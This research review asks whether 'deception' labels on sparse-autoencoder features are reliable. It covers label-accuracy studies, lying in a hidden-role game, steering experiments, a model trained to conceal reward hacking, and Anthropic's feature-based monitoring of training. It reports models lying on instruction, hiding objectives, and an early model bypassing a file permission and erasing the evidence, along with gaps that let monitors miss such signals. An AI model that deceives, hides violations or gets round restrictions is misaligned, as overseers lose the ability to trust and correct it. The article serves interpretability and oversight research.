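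Tian and colleagues tested whether the failures occurred because GPT-4.1 mini had written poor imitations. They showed human judges 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real activating passages and texts written for other features, without saying which was which. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's own passages, compared with 83% of the real ones, and called only one of the 62 unrelated. This suggests that the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the quality of the imitations.

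In early trials, the researchers also added automatically written feature descriptions to the instructions for GPT-4.1 mini, which already had 15 passages to work from. The descriptions made the texts it generated less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, the researchers attributed this to descriptions that were sometimes too general or imprecise.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider. An investigator might choose a wide SAE because it has a separate feature for, say, insurance fraud, but that feature may fire less reliably on insurance fraud.

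These results cover only features that fire fairly often. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 passed the researchers' filters, which required 15 activating passages in two million tokens and consistent firing on shortened versions of those passages. Paulo and colleagues ran into the same limit when they scored labels at scale. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 features, an average of 30% of the features in each layer fired no more than 200 times in ten million tokens of web text, and 15% never fired. With text closer to the model's training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%. A feature specific to the model's own lying would probably fire rarely too, in which case the published accuracy figures would not apply to it.

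### Labeling models that test each other

In many pipelines, the model that writes a label also checks it. Dugan and colleagues use this method, and the strictest version of their text detector uses only features whose descriptions score above 0.7. If the model misunderstands its own description in the same way when writing and checking it, the error won't show up in the score.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested labels using two open models of similar size, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral. Each model wrote one-sentence descriptions of features, and the other had to predict from the description alone which excerpts activated the feature. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on eight target models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and tested 100 random features and the 100 most important features of each. They measured a feature's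 importance by how much worse the target model predicted text when the feature's strength was set to zero.

The measure, AUROC, is the probability that the testing model gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen excerpt that activates the feature than to one that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

For the random features, average AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.83, depending on the target model and on which model wrote the labels. The non-activating excerpts in this test were random. Delisle and Tan also ran a harder version, using non-activating excerpts where a feature with a similar direction fired, a kind of counterexample EleutherAI had proposed. The averages then fell to between 0.64 and 0.71, so the testing model picked the right excerpt only about two times in three. The harder test is more relevant to a deception label, because an investigator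 will seldom need to tell deception from unrelated text. The hard cases are irony, fiction, negotiation and honest mistakes.

The most important features did much worse in five of the eight models. Their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.57, close to guessing, when Qwen wrote the descriptions, and between 0.59 and 0.67 when Mistral wrote them.

Delisle and Tan attribute this to a few enormous activation values on certain tokens, which make one direction account for more than 90% of the variance in these models. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, and the one it learns is arbitrary. Setting any of these features to zero disrupts the combination and harms the model's predictions, so the features look important. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start. A description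 of such a feature can be expected to predict little. After the researchers retrained the SAEs with the dominant direction removed, average AUROC for the most important features in these five models rose to between 0.70 and 0.76.

The other three models, one Llama and two Gemma, did not have this problem, and retraining lowered the scores for two of them. The SAEs were also much smaller than those on Neuronpedia. Still, the result is a warning that, in some models, the features picked out by their effect on the model have the least trustworthy labels.

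### One meaning in four forms

All of the tests so far used English or mostly English text. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether features labeled with a topic still fire when the same sentence appears in another language or alphabet. Serbian suits this test because Serbs write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so two versions of a sentence can differ only in their letters.

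Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, about a third each from news, educational books and travel guides. The collection had each sentence in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic, and a program produced the Serbian Latin version. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected. The target model was Gemma 3 27B, with SAEs of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope 2. The labels came from Neuronpedia, where both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had labeled the features.

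The test has three steps:

1. Find every feature that fires on both the English original of a sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These two texts share no alphabet, language or wording, so a feature that fires on both is probably responding to meaning.
2. Keep the features whose labels describe content, such as "diseases and conditions", and drop those whose labels describe form, such as a label about Cyrillic characters. Another Claude model made this decision.
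3. Run the other versions of the sentence and count how often the feature fails to fire. The share of failures is the miss rate.

The table shows the miss rates, in percent, for features with labels by Claude Sonnet.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Serbian average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 21.0 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 21.5 |
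| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 24.1 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 30.1 |

At layer 53, deep in the model, the features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases but 30.1% of the Serbian versions. Miss rates for Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin script were nearly equal at layer 16, but by layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). For example, a feature labeled "musical instruments" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about moving a violin bow, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. Smaller models had the same pattern. In the last layer tested of Gemma 3 1B, the average miss rate was 53.8% for Serbian and 5.9% for English.

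Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text a model saw most often in training. English makes up roughly 40 to 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Russian makes up 6 to 7%, and Serbian about 0.25%, most of it probably in Latin letters. The miss rates rise as these shares fall, though the study did not test the explanation directly.

Karne chose features because they fired on the English original, which gives an English paraphrase an advantage over a Serbian translation, so Karne treats the cross-language figures as upper bounds on the gap. The comparison of the two alphabets is fairer because Karne used neither to choose the features. Karne also checks the SAE only at the last token of each sentence. A feature that fired on the word for "violin" in the middle but not at the end would count as a miss, so a monitor that checks every token might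 miss less.

Karne checked 60 of the missed cases by hand and found that 92% of the labels described the feature's top passages at least partly. But only 58% of the sentences that the feature had missed contained the labeled concept, even partly. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. That sentence doesn't fit the label, so the surprising event in such cases is the firing in English. The 58% is a rough figure because Karne was the only judge and could see which version the feature had missed. Still, the miss rate of 34.6% for Cyrillic can't be read simply as the share of cases in which a feature overlooked the topic named by its label, because some of the missed sentences didn't contain that topic.

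For deception, the practical danger is that an auditor will misread comparisons between languages. Suppose an auditor counts how often a deception feature fires while a model serves customers in English and in Serbian. If the feature behaves like the ones in this study, it will fire less in Serbian even if the model lies equally often in both languages, and the auditor may conclude that the model is more honest with its Serbian customers.

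### Why agreement between labeling models did not help

In the Serbian study, checking labels against those from a second labeling model would have given false reassurance. Claude and Gemini often wrote nearly the same label, and both labeled the violin-bow feature "musical instruments". When Karne repeated the analysis with Gemini's labels, the features missed Cyrillic 1.36 times as often as Latin at layer 53, compared with 1.35 times with Claude's labels.

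Both models had labeled the features from passages that activated them. These passages can show what a feature responds to, but not which versions of a sentence fail to activate it. Two careful labelers working from the same incomplete evidence will tend to agree, so their agreement shows only that they interpreted the evidence in the same way.

The fault was also in the features, so a second label can't fix it. Once a label had been accepted as describing content, its wording no longer affected the calculation, which used only whether the feature fired on the Serbian sentence. When Karne repeated the analysis without removing any features because of their labels, the ratio between the alphabets stayed about the same.

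The exchange between Qwen and Mistral was a better test, because each model had to use the other's description to predict the feature's firing on new excerpts. It exposed some bad descriptions that a comparison of wording might have missed. But all the excerpts came from English Wikipedia articles, so this test would also have missed a feature that fails in Serbian.

The deception labels that three labeling models gave the Gemma 2 feature are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. They are good evidence that the passages that activate the feature most strongly contain words like "deceive" and "trick". But they give no independent reason to think that the feature also activates on deception in other languages, in other wording, or in the model's own answers.

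### Why there is no single error rate

These results can't be combined into a single error rate, such as "labels are wrong 40% of the time", because the studies measured different things. Suppose a feature labeled "forgery" fires on 60 of 100 passages about forgery and on 5 of 100 other passages. The label is then wrong for 40% of the forgery passages, but for only about 8% of the passages on which the feature fires.

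- Its label precision is 0.60, so a study of miss rates would report 40%.
- Its balanced accuracy, the average of 60% and 95%, is about 0.78.
- Its label recall on these 200 passages is 60 out of 65, or 0.92.
- In ordinary text where one passage in a hundred is about forgery, its label recall is about 0.11, because the false alarms on the other 99 passages far outnumber the correct firings.

All four figures are for the same feature with the same label. An average of different kinds of figures from different studies would not measure anything.

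The studies also sampled different features. Huang and colleagues tested features with top-scoring labels, Tian and colleagues tested features that fire often, and Karne tested features that already worked in two languages. Huang and colleagues counted a feature as firing if it was active on any token of a phrase, while Karne counted only the last token of a sentence. Paulo and colleagues found that scoring methods can give conflicting results even within a single project. A label that names the right word but not its context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

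Nearly all of the studies found features that fail to fire on text where the label, or the feature's own passages, would lead a reader to expect it. This is a problem of label precision, and it can cause an investigator to miss deception. Label recall has had less attention. The neuron audit reported it separately, as 0.50, while the later tests mostly measured label precision or a mixture of the two. All the tests used text that the target model read, not statements that it had reason to make falsely.

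None of these studies measured the accuracy of deception labels. Karne mentions "deception" as a label that might fail in another language, but does not test one. There is some reason to expect such labels to do worse than average. Sentences about musical instruments are easy to write and check, but texts written from the label "deception" would most likely be stories about liars, which can't show whether the feature fires when the target model itself lies. Testing that requires a model that researchers know is lying.

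## Deception-labeled features observed while models lie

Since 2025 a few groups have studied the features of models that were lying or doing something close to it. Their results bear on whether any features carry a signal of lying and, separately, on whether the features labeled "deception" are the ones that do.

### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw and colleagues based their test on Secret Hitler, a party game of hidden loyalties. In their version, Secret Agenda, three of the five players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is the Fascist Leader. If the players elect the Leader as president, the Fascists win at once. The model plays the Leader. It receives a prepared transcript of five rounds and the start of a sixth, in which it has just become a candidate. Two players ask it to say directly which side it is on, and one warns that silence will count as an admission. The rules forbid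 lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and a newly elected president can pardon offenders. The model then writes its speech.

The setup makes lies easy to identify because the prompt states the model's role. If the model calls itself a Liberal, the statement is false and contradicts the prompt. Some models also produced visible reasoning before the speech, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's included the words "since the system can't verify, you can lie".

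All 38 models lied at least once, but this is weak evidence about how often they lie, because DeLeeuw and colleagues ran each model between 2 and 30 times. A model that lied in one game in ten would have a 96% chance ($1 - 0.9^{30}$) of lying at least once in 30 games. DeLeeuw and colleagues report a lying rate of 100% for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and 20% for Grok 3, which lied in two games out of ten. They acknowledge that most samples are too small for statistical inference, and they lost some records when Hugging Face closed the chat service they were using.

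They also changed the story to see whether the political theme mattered. With factions called Snails and Slugs, all six models they tried lied at least once. In a version with Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet told the other players it was aligned with the Liars.

The prompt opens by instructing the model to play "ruthlessly to win". DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this rules out any claim about models that deceive unprompted. The setup also complicates the test of the features, because the speech doesn't mislead the person who typed the prompt and the other players don't exist. A model might represent its speech as lines for a character, in which case a deception feature could correctly remain inactive. The feature would then be of limited use to an investigator, since a model that gives a customer a false answer might also be playing a character, such as a salesman.

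### Which features fired

DeLeeuw and colleagues searched Neuronpedia for deception features in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, then checked whether they activated during lies. Features 14971 ("deception and betrayal"), 6442 ("deception and manipulation"), 10248 ("misinformation in news contexts") and 1741 ("falsehoods in political speech") were inactive in most of the lies. The inactivity of feature 1741 is the most surprising, because the game produces falsehoods in political speech. Only feature 5665 ("secrecy in interactions") activated reliably.

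Taken at face value, these results mean that the labeled features have low recall as lie detectors. But the paper gives no firing rate for any of them and doesn't say how many lies it examined. Small numbers would leave a lot of room. If a feature stayed silent in all of $n$ lies, the highest true firing rate that fits this at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is about 26% for 10 lies and 9.5% for 30. "Dormant in most" is weaker than silent in all. An appendix also describes features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", without making clear whether the keyword search or the activations flagged them.

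Where in the text the researchers looked also matters. The full prompt describes Secret Agenda as a game of deception and quotes a law against deception in speeches. A feature that tracked deception as a topic should fire while the model reads those lines. If feature 14971 didn't fire even there, its label is wrong even as a description of a topic. If it fired on the prompt but not during the speech, the label may accurately describe a topic feature that has nothing to do with the model's own lying. The paper doesn't separate these cases.

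Some of the lies that DeLeeuw and colleagues used came from GPT-4 rather than Gemma. They were taken from an earlier study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid from its manager that it had acted on inside information. The labeled features did not activate when Gemma processed GPT-4's reports to the manager. This is evidence against using them to detect deceptive text, but it does not show how they behave when Gemma itself lies.

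Feature 5665's reliable firing is no evidence that it detects lies. The game's roles and loyalties are secret, and the word "secret" is in its title, so the feature might fire just as reliably when the model tells the truth. The paper reports no comparison with honest speeches. If the model lies in 90% of games, a feature that fires in every game will catch every lie and be right 90% of the time, but it will give no information about which games contain the lies.

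### Steering more than a hundred features

DeLeeuw and colleagues next tried to stop the lying. They switched to Llama 3.3 70B, for which the interpretability company Goodfire had released an SAE. Goodfire's dashboard let them set a feature anywhere from -1, which they describe as complete suppression, to +1, the maximum. In the Snails and Slugs game, they adjusted over 100 hand-picked features with labels about deception, lying, scheming, concealment and identity.

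The model kept claiming to be a Snail when the researchers set the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either its minimum or its maximum. It lied openly with "Deceptive or manipulative tricks" at its minimum, and its output became incoherent at the maximum. For comparison, the researchers suppressed a feature labeled "Bananas and banana-related concepts", and the model stopped mentioning bananas.

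The banana result shows that the dashboard could remove a topic. But a Slug can claim to be a Snail without mentioning deception, so turning down a feature for the topic of deception should not prevent the lie. This is roughly what happened. The failure to prevent lying therefore fits accurate topic labels as well as wrong ones.

An appendix lists three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but it badly damaged the coherence of the output.
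- Maximizing "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
- Maximizing "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise drew no lies.

These exceptions deserve more attention than they get in the paper. One feature that affected honesty had a label about grammar, so a search for "deception" would have missed it. The only feature that could induce lying had a deception label, though the label was about the victims. If that effect persisted over many trials, it would be evidence that at least one deception-labeled feature can help produce a falsehood.

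DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be inaccurate, or that lying may depend on computations spread across many features. They also consider that the features involved in lying may be needed to play the game, so that turning them down disrupts play before it reduces lying. They call the work preliminary and do not report how many games they ran per feature. If they ran only a handful, they could easily have missed a setting that cut the lying rate from 95% to 70%.

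### The same label, with a large effect

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered the same model through Goodfire's interface and found large effects. They were studying reports of subjective experience rather than lies in a game. Several commercial models had given such reports when told to keep focusing on their own focus, and the researchers wanted to know whether this was role-play. If so, they reasoned, amplifying features for deception and role-play should make the reports more common.

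They present six such features. Two are labeled "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona", and a third has the same label as the "tactical deception" feature in the Snails and Slugs test. In the main experiment, they picked two to four features at random for each trial and steered them together, at strengths between 0.4 and 0.6 in either direction. After the self-focus prompt, they asked the model whether it was conscious. The answer was yes in 96% of the 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% of the 50 trials with the features amplified.

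Their other test matters more for judging whether deception labels are reliable. They applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The model answered 44% of the questions truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. It was more truthful under suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. They had chosen the features for their connection with deception and role-play, and steering them changed the model's truthfulness in the direction one would expect from the labels. This is the strongest published support for deception labels on SAE features.

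The paper reports no TruthfulQA score for the model without steering, so it is hard to tell how much support this result provides. If the unsteered model scores 30%, suppressing the features made it more truthful. If it scores 50%, suppressing them made it slightly less truthful and amplifying them made it much less truthful, so the features would look less like a control for honesty.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with random features steered equally hard, and recent work makes this a serious omission. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) summarizes a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random-feature baselines performed about as well as trained SAEs, including in tests that edit a model's behavior. It also cites Ronge and colleagues, who found that feature steering in Llama 3.1 depended heavily on layer, strength and context. Steering twenty random sets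 of features by the same amounts would have shown how often a 24-percentage-point gap appears with labels unrelated to deception.

A wrong answer on TruthfulQA is not necessarily a lie, because a model that repeats a popular myth may have no better information. Berg and colleagues had another language model mark every answer as "truthful" or "deceptive", so honest mistakes were counted as deception. To show an effect on lying, they would have had to pick questions that the unsteered model reliably gets right and count how often amplification made it answer them falsely. Even then, confusion could have caused the false answers.

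The researchers' interpretation of the consciousness result is more disputed. They write that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experience, since suppressing deception features made it claim to have experience. They don't claim that the model is conscious. But their inference assumes that the feature labels are correct. One critical commentary raised the possibility that the researchers had suppressed something other than deception, in which case the answers aren't evidence about the model's sincerity.

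The published sample answers give some support to this objection. With the features amplified, the model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and described its words as "a fabrication of awareness". These sound like answers with the subject of fakery mixed in. When Anthropic amplified a Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude similarly brought up the bridge in conversations about pizza. A model steered toward the subject of illusion would naturally describe its own awareness as an illusion, whether or not it was deceiving anybody.

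Berg and colleagues ran controls against two simpler explanations. One is that suppression just pushes the model toward "yes". They repeated the steering after prompts about Roman history, after prompts about consciousness as a concept, and with no preparation, and got no claims of experience in 20 trials of each. This is good evidence against a simple bias, though there may be subtler ones. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes other steering experiments with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Steering did not make the models generally more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, but it did make them say "yes" more often to absurd questions closely related to the one under study. Berg and colleagues don't report asking any absurd questions of that kind.

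The other explanation is that suppressing the features weakens the effect of the training that makes a model avoid unwelcome statements, including claims to be conscious. Berg and colleagues tested this with prompts for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content. With the features suppressed, the ratings stayed at or near the bottom of a five-point scale, so the safety training seems to have remained effective. With the features amplified, toxicity averaged 2.05, against 1.00 under suppression. Berg and colleagues don't count this as a systematic effect, and with 20 trials it may be noise, but it is a reason to check whether the features do more than their labels suggest.

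The two sets of results don't contradict each other. DeLeeuw and colleagues tested whether steering stopped the lying in a game where the prompt told the model to win, and Berg and colleagues measured changes in rates over many trials. Berg and colleagues also kept steering strengths within 0.6 of zero, where Goodfire reports that steering is most stable, while DeLeeuw and colleagues went to 1, where some outputs became incoherent. An experiment that ran Snails and Slugs at the milder strengths, counted the lies, and repeated the games with random features could resolve much of the uncertainty.

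Neither steering experiment measured whether the labeled features activate when the model lies without steering. According to Berg and colleagues, Goodfire's method adds a scaled copy of the feature to the activations, which can change the output even if the feature was inactive. A feature could therefore push the model toward falsehood when steered but stay inactive whenever the model lies without steering, in which case an investigator would find no sign of it in the logs.

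### Features for keeping a secret

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) starts from behavior rather than from a search for labels, and reports features whose labels fit well. The study used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and transcoders that came with feature descriptions. In each of the 100 prompts, the system message gives a nonsense word and says, in varying wording, that it must stay hidden, and the user then asks for the word.

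For each prompt, they built a graph showing how features feed into each other and into the answer. Starting from words like "hidden" and "confidential", they followed the links by hand and noted features connected with secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept the 112 features that, when steered, flipped an answer between revealing the word and withholding it. They steered by adding or subtracting five times a feature's strength, so a strength of $x$ became $6x$ or $-4x$.

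They then turned down the ten features that appeared in the most prompts, which made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Two of these features, "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", had far more outgoing links than the rest. Turning down just this pair also made the model reveal the word every time, compared with an average of 45.8% for pairs drawn from the other eight. Turning the pair up made the model withhold the word in 17.3% of the cases where it had revealed it, compared with 3.7%.

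This is better evidence of a causal role than either of the Llama studies, but the behavior isn't lying. Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information on instruction, and they count every answer that doesn't contain the word as deceptive, even a truthful reply such as "I can't share that." A garbled answer would also count, which could account for some of the effect of turning features up. At that strength, the ten features also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had been withholding it, so the steering was disrupting the model as well as directing it.

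The comparison groups are also odd. Lim and colleagues drew them from the other features on their list, each of which had already flipped an answer, so the test included no ordinary features. They report a p-value below 0.001 for the pair, but they compared it with only 28 other pairs. Ranking the pair among these could not give a p-value below 1/29, or about 0.03, so the smaller figure must depend on some further assumption.

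The labels seem accurate here. A feature for secrets helped the model keep a secret it had been told to keep. Feature 5665, which fired during Secret Agenda, also has a label about secrecy. In both cases the prompt introduces the subject of secrecy, and a feature that responds to that subject will be active whether the model lies, politely declines or confesses. Such features would probably also be active in a bank's assistant that properly refuses to disclose another customer's balance.

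### Signals found without labels

DeLeeuw and colleagues also ran an analysis that did not use the labels. They combined phrases from the study of GPT-4 as a stock trader into 149 prompts that tempt a model to trade on inside information, and sorted a Llama model's answers into three classes. They classed an answer as "engagement" if the model made the trade, "helpful" if it found the trade but did not make it, and "refusal" otherwise. They averaged each SAE feature over the engagement answers and over the refusals, and ranked the features by the gap between the two averages. When they plotted the examples by their feature strengths, the two classes formed visible clusters.

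The features separated responses that traded from responses that refused, although the paper's abstract describes this as separating deceptive from compliant responses. A trader who bought the shares and told the manager exactly why would count as engagement, and one who declined but gave a false reason would count as refusal. The features with the largest gaps were labeled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These labels fit the difference between an answer that places an order and one that explains the law. The features were also not tested on new examples, and with about 65,000 to choose from, some will separate 149 examples by luck.

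An independent researcher made a larger comparison that comes closer to deception, using a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit flaws in a reward system and to hide this objective when asked. The model's public training data has 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that conceals the objective and one that admits it. The researcher ran every answer through the model, averaged the layer 50 activations across each answer, and passed the average through an SAE with 65,536 features.

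Because testing so many features will produce some differences that look significant by chance, the analysis used a strict threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of features, or about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$. By the researcher's count, 43 features passed, all stronger in the concealing answers. The count is rough, since one of the five features printed as examples has a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which misses the threshold. The published code also compares the two sets of answers with an unpaired test, although the text describes a paired one.

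The researcher described two of the features after reading the text that activated them most, and neither description is about lying. Feature 6725 fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to". Feature 53054 fires when an answer praises the question and then moves away from it. The researcher also ran the same answers through the original model to see whether training had created the differences. The table shows how much stronger four features were, on average, in the concealing answers.

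| Feature | Description | Model trained to conceal | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53054 | Praise, then deflection | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 6725 | Stock self-description of an AI | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 33404 | None given | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 57634 | None given | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

The original model had no hidden objective to conceal, so if feature 53054 still responds more to the concealing answers in that model, it must be responding to their wording. Feature 57634, which missed the strict threshold, shows an even larger difference in the original model. Feature 33404 is a better candidate for tracking concealment, because its difference appears only after the training. Nobody has tested whether steering it changes what the model's answers reveal.

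Both models were processing answers from a data set, without the conversations that led to them. The features therefore respond to text that conceals something, and it is not yet known whether they also fire when the trained model conceals something in its own words. The differences disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation, so a monitor that summarized entire conversations would have missed them. A monitor that checked feature 53054 on each answer would presumably flag many honest replies that begin with "That's an excellent question".

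Features can correlate with concealment, at least in this one model, but a search for "deception" would probably have missed the ones with descriptions.

### SAE features against raw activations

If SAEs separate a model's concepts cleanly, a lie detector built on SAE features should outperform one built on the raw activations. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared the two at layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, using a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 features. They trained classifiers on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a data set of honest answers and of lies by fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They then tested the classifiers on four other kinds of lie from a benchmark of lies told by open models. None of the classifiers used feature labels.

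The measure is again AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5. The middle columns of the table give the results for logistic regression, the simplest classifier. The last two columns come from a more favorable test, in which Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, filled in "No" as its reply, and trained a new classifier on the activations at that point. They trained it on half of the data set they then used to test it.

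| The lie | Raw, trained on DolusChat | SAE, trained on DolusChat | Raw, trained on same kind of lie | SAE, trained on same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human, on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
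| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE features gave no clear advantage in any comparison, and the study's more elaborate classifiers showed much the same pattern. Moustafa and colleagues tested a single layer and ran no significance tests, so the small differences between the raw and SAE results are weak evidence either way. For three of the four kinds of lie, a classifier trained on that kind could detect the lies fairly well from either representation, so the SAE did not destroy the information.

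The classifiers mostly failed on a new kind of lie. Three of the four scores in each DolusChat column are close to chance or below it. In the last row, the classifiers tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues suspect that the model represents a plain fabrication quite differently from a denial made under safety pressure. They add that the gap between their training data and the test prompts probably contributes.

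The experiment didn't use deception labels, but its result bears on them. If one of the 131,072 features fired on lies of all these kinds and rarely on anything else, it would also have fired on the lies in DolusChat. A classifier with access to every feature should then have given it a large weight and done well on the new lies, but it did not. A general lie feature may still exist, because a thousand examples is a small training set for so many features and the right feature could be in another layer. But a feature chosen because its label is "deception" would have to do better than the classifier without any training on lies.

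Detectors that learn from examples of lies, such as those in *Telling FIBS* (2026) and Anthropic's 2026 lie-detector study, don't need feature labels. Building one requires a collection of known lies, and anyone with such a collection can also count how often a deception-labeled feature fires on it.

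## Deception labels in developers' reports on their own models

### The 2024 warning

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton and colleagues listed features for lying, deception and power-seeking among those that might matter for safety. The list also included features for backdoors in code, bias, sycophancy and dangerous content such as instructions for making bioweapons. They called the research very preliminary and warned readers "not to read too much into the mere existence of such features", since a model can know about lies without lying.

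The warning is about the existence of a feature. Two years later, Anthropic reported that such features fired while a model was hiding something. This is better evidence than existence alone, but a feature that only reflected knowledge of deception could also fire at such moments, so the 2024 distinction still applies.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, raises the concern that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", because most of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's firings have nothing to do with the bridge. The original paper's data partly support this. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well roughly 1,000 firings of each of four simple features matched the feature's description. The strong firings matched well, but some of the bridge feature's weaker firings were on other bridges and monuments.

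### Choosing features for Mythos Preview

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, when they announce a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, uses feature labels extensively. Anthropic released the model only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Early versions sometimes broke rules to finish a task, and in a few cases they also hid what they had done.

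The researchers trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. They used a saved copy of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Their description of the method doesn't include the number of features or any explanation scores.

The researchers started from a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behavior, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for these concepts, and the researchers used the pairs to find matching features. They also added features that had stood out in individual transcripts.

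Selecting features with pairs of texts is sounder than searching a directory for the word "deception", as DeLeeuw and colleagues did, because a feature is selected only if it responds differently to the two texts in a pair. How much sounder depends on the pairs. Comparing a text about a con man with one about an honest salesman will find a feature for the topic of deception, while comparing an assistant's lie with its truthful answer to the same question may find something closer to the act of deceiving. Anthropic gives no examples of the pairs it used to select SAE features.

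It also doesn't state who or what wrote the labels. Its figures do show the passages that activate each feature most strongly and the words the feature promotes, so a reader can check whether a label such as "strategic manipulation" fits those passages. As on Neuronpedia, the figures leave out weaker activations and texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

### Flagging training transcripts

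Anthropic used the features to monitor reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The researchers periodically sampled transcripts and measured each feature's peak strength in each one. They flagged a transcript if a feature's peak strength was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

A flag therefore means that a feature fired unusually strongly compared with other transcripts. If the new transcripts resembled the calibration set, each feature would flag about 1% of them even if the model never deceived anyone. For $m$ features whose strongest firings were unrelated to each other, the share of ordinary transcripts with at least one flag would be

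$$1 - 0.99^{m}$$

which is about 18% for 20 features and 39% for 50.

Most of the work comes after transcripts are flagged. A pipeline based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. They then filtered for worrying behavior and read the worst cases themselves. Anthropic clearly recognizes that these features respond to topics as well as to the model's own acts. Unfortunately, it doesn't report how many transcripts it removed for this reason, which would give outsiders some idea of how much evidence a firing provides on its own.

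The published examples can't be used to estimate the missing error rate. They were all selected for worrying behavior, so each pairs a worrying label with worrying behavior. They do show that the pipeline can find real problems in training.

In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired as the model searched the file system for files about how its work would be scored. The search may have been improper, but the model had told nobody anything false. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Anthropic worried that training on such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones. Alternatively, the feature may respond to getting around obstacles in general, and its label may be more dramatic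 than most of what it fires on.

### An innocent reason for removing traces

Anthropic also examined the features in two transcripts where early versions of the model had covered up a violation. Both came from internal sessions with Claude Code, its coding tool. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none in those from the final version. At that rate, a feature that flagged 1% of transcripts would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every cover-up, so such a feature would be a poor way to find them. Reading the features in a transcript already under suspicion is a more promising use.

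In one transcript, the model needed to edit files but lacked permission. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and used the word "sneaky" to describe its approach. It designed the workaround to delete itself afterwards, and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic accepts that this reason is technically plausible, but features related to strategic manipulation fired as the model ran the cleanup commands. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions fired as it wrote the line that activated the workaround.

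Several other pieces of evidence bear on whether the model was tidying up or hiding something:

- The model had just bypassed a restriction, and the cleanup removed the evidence.
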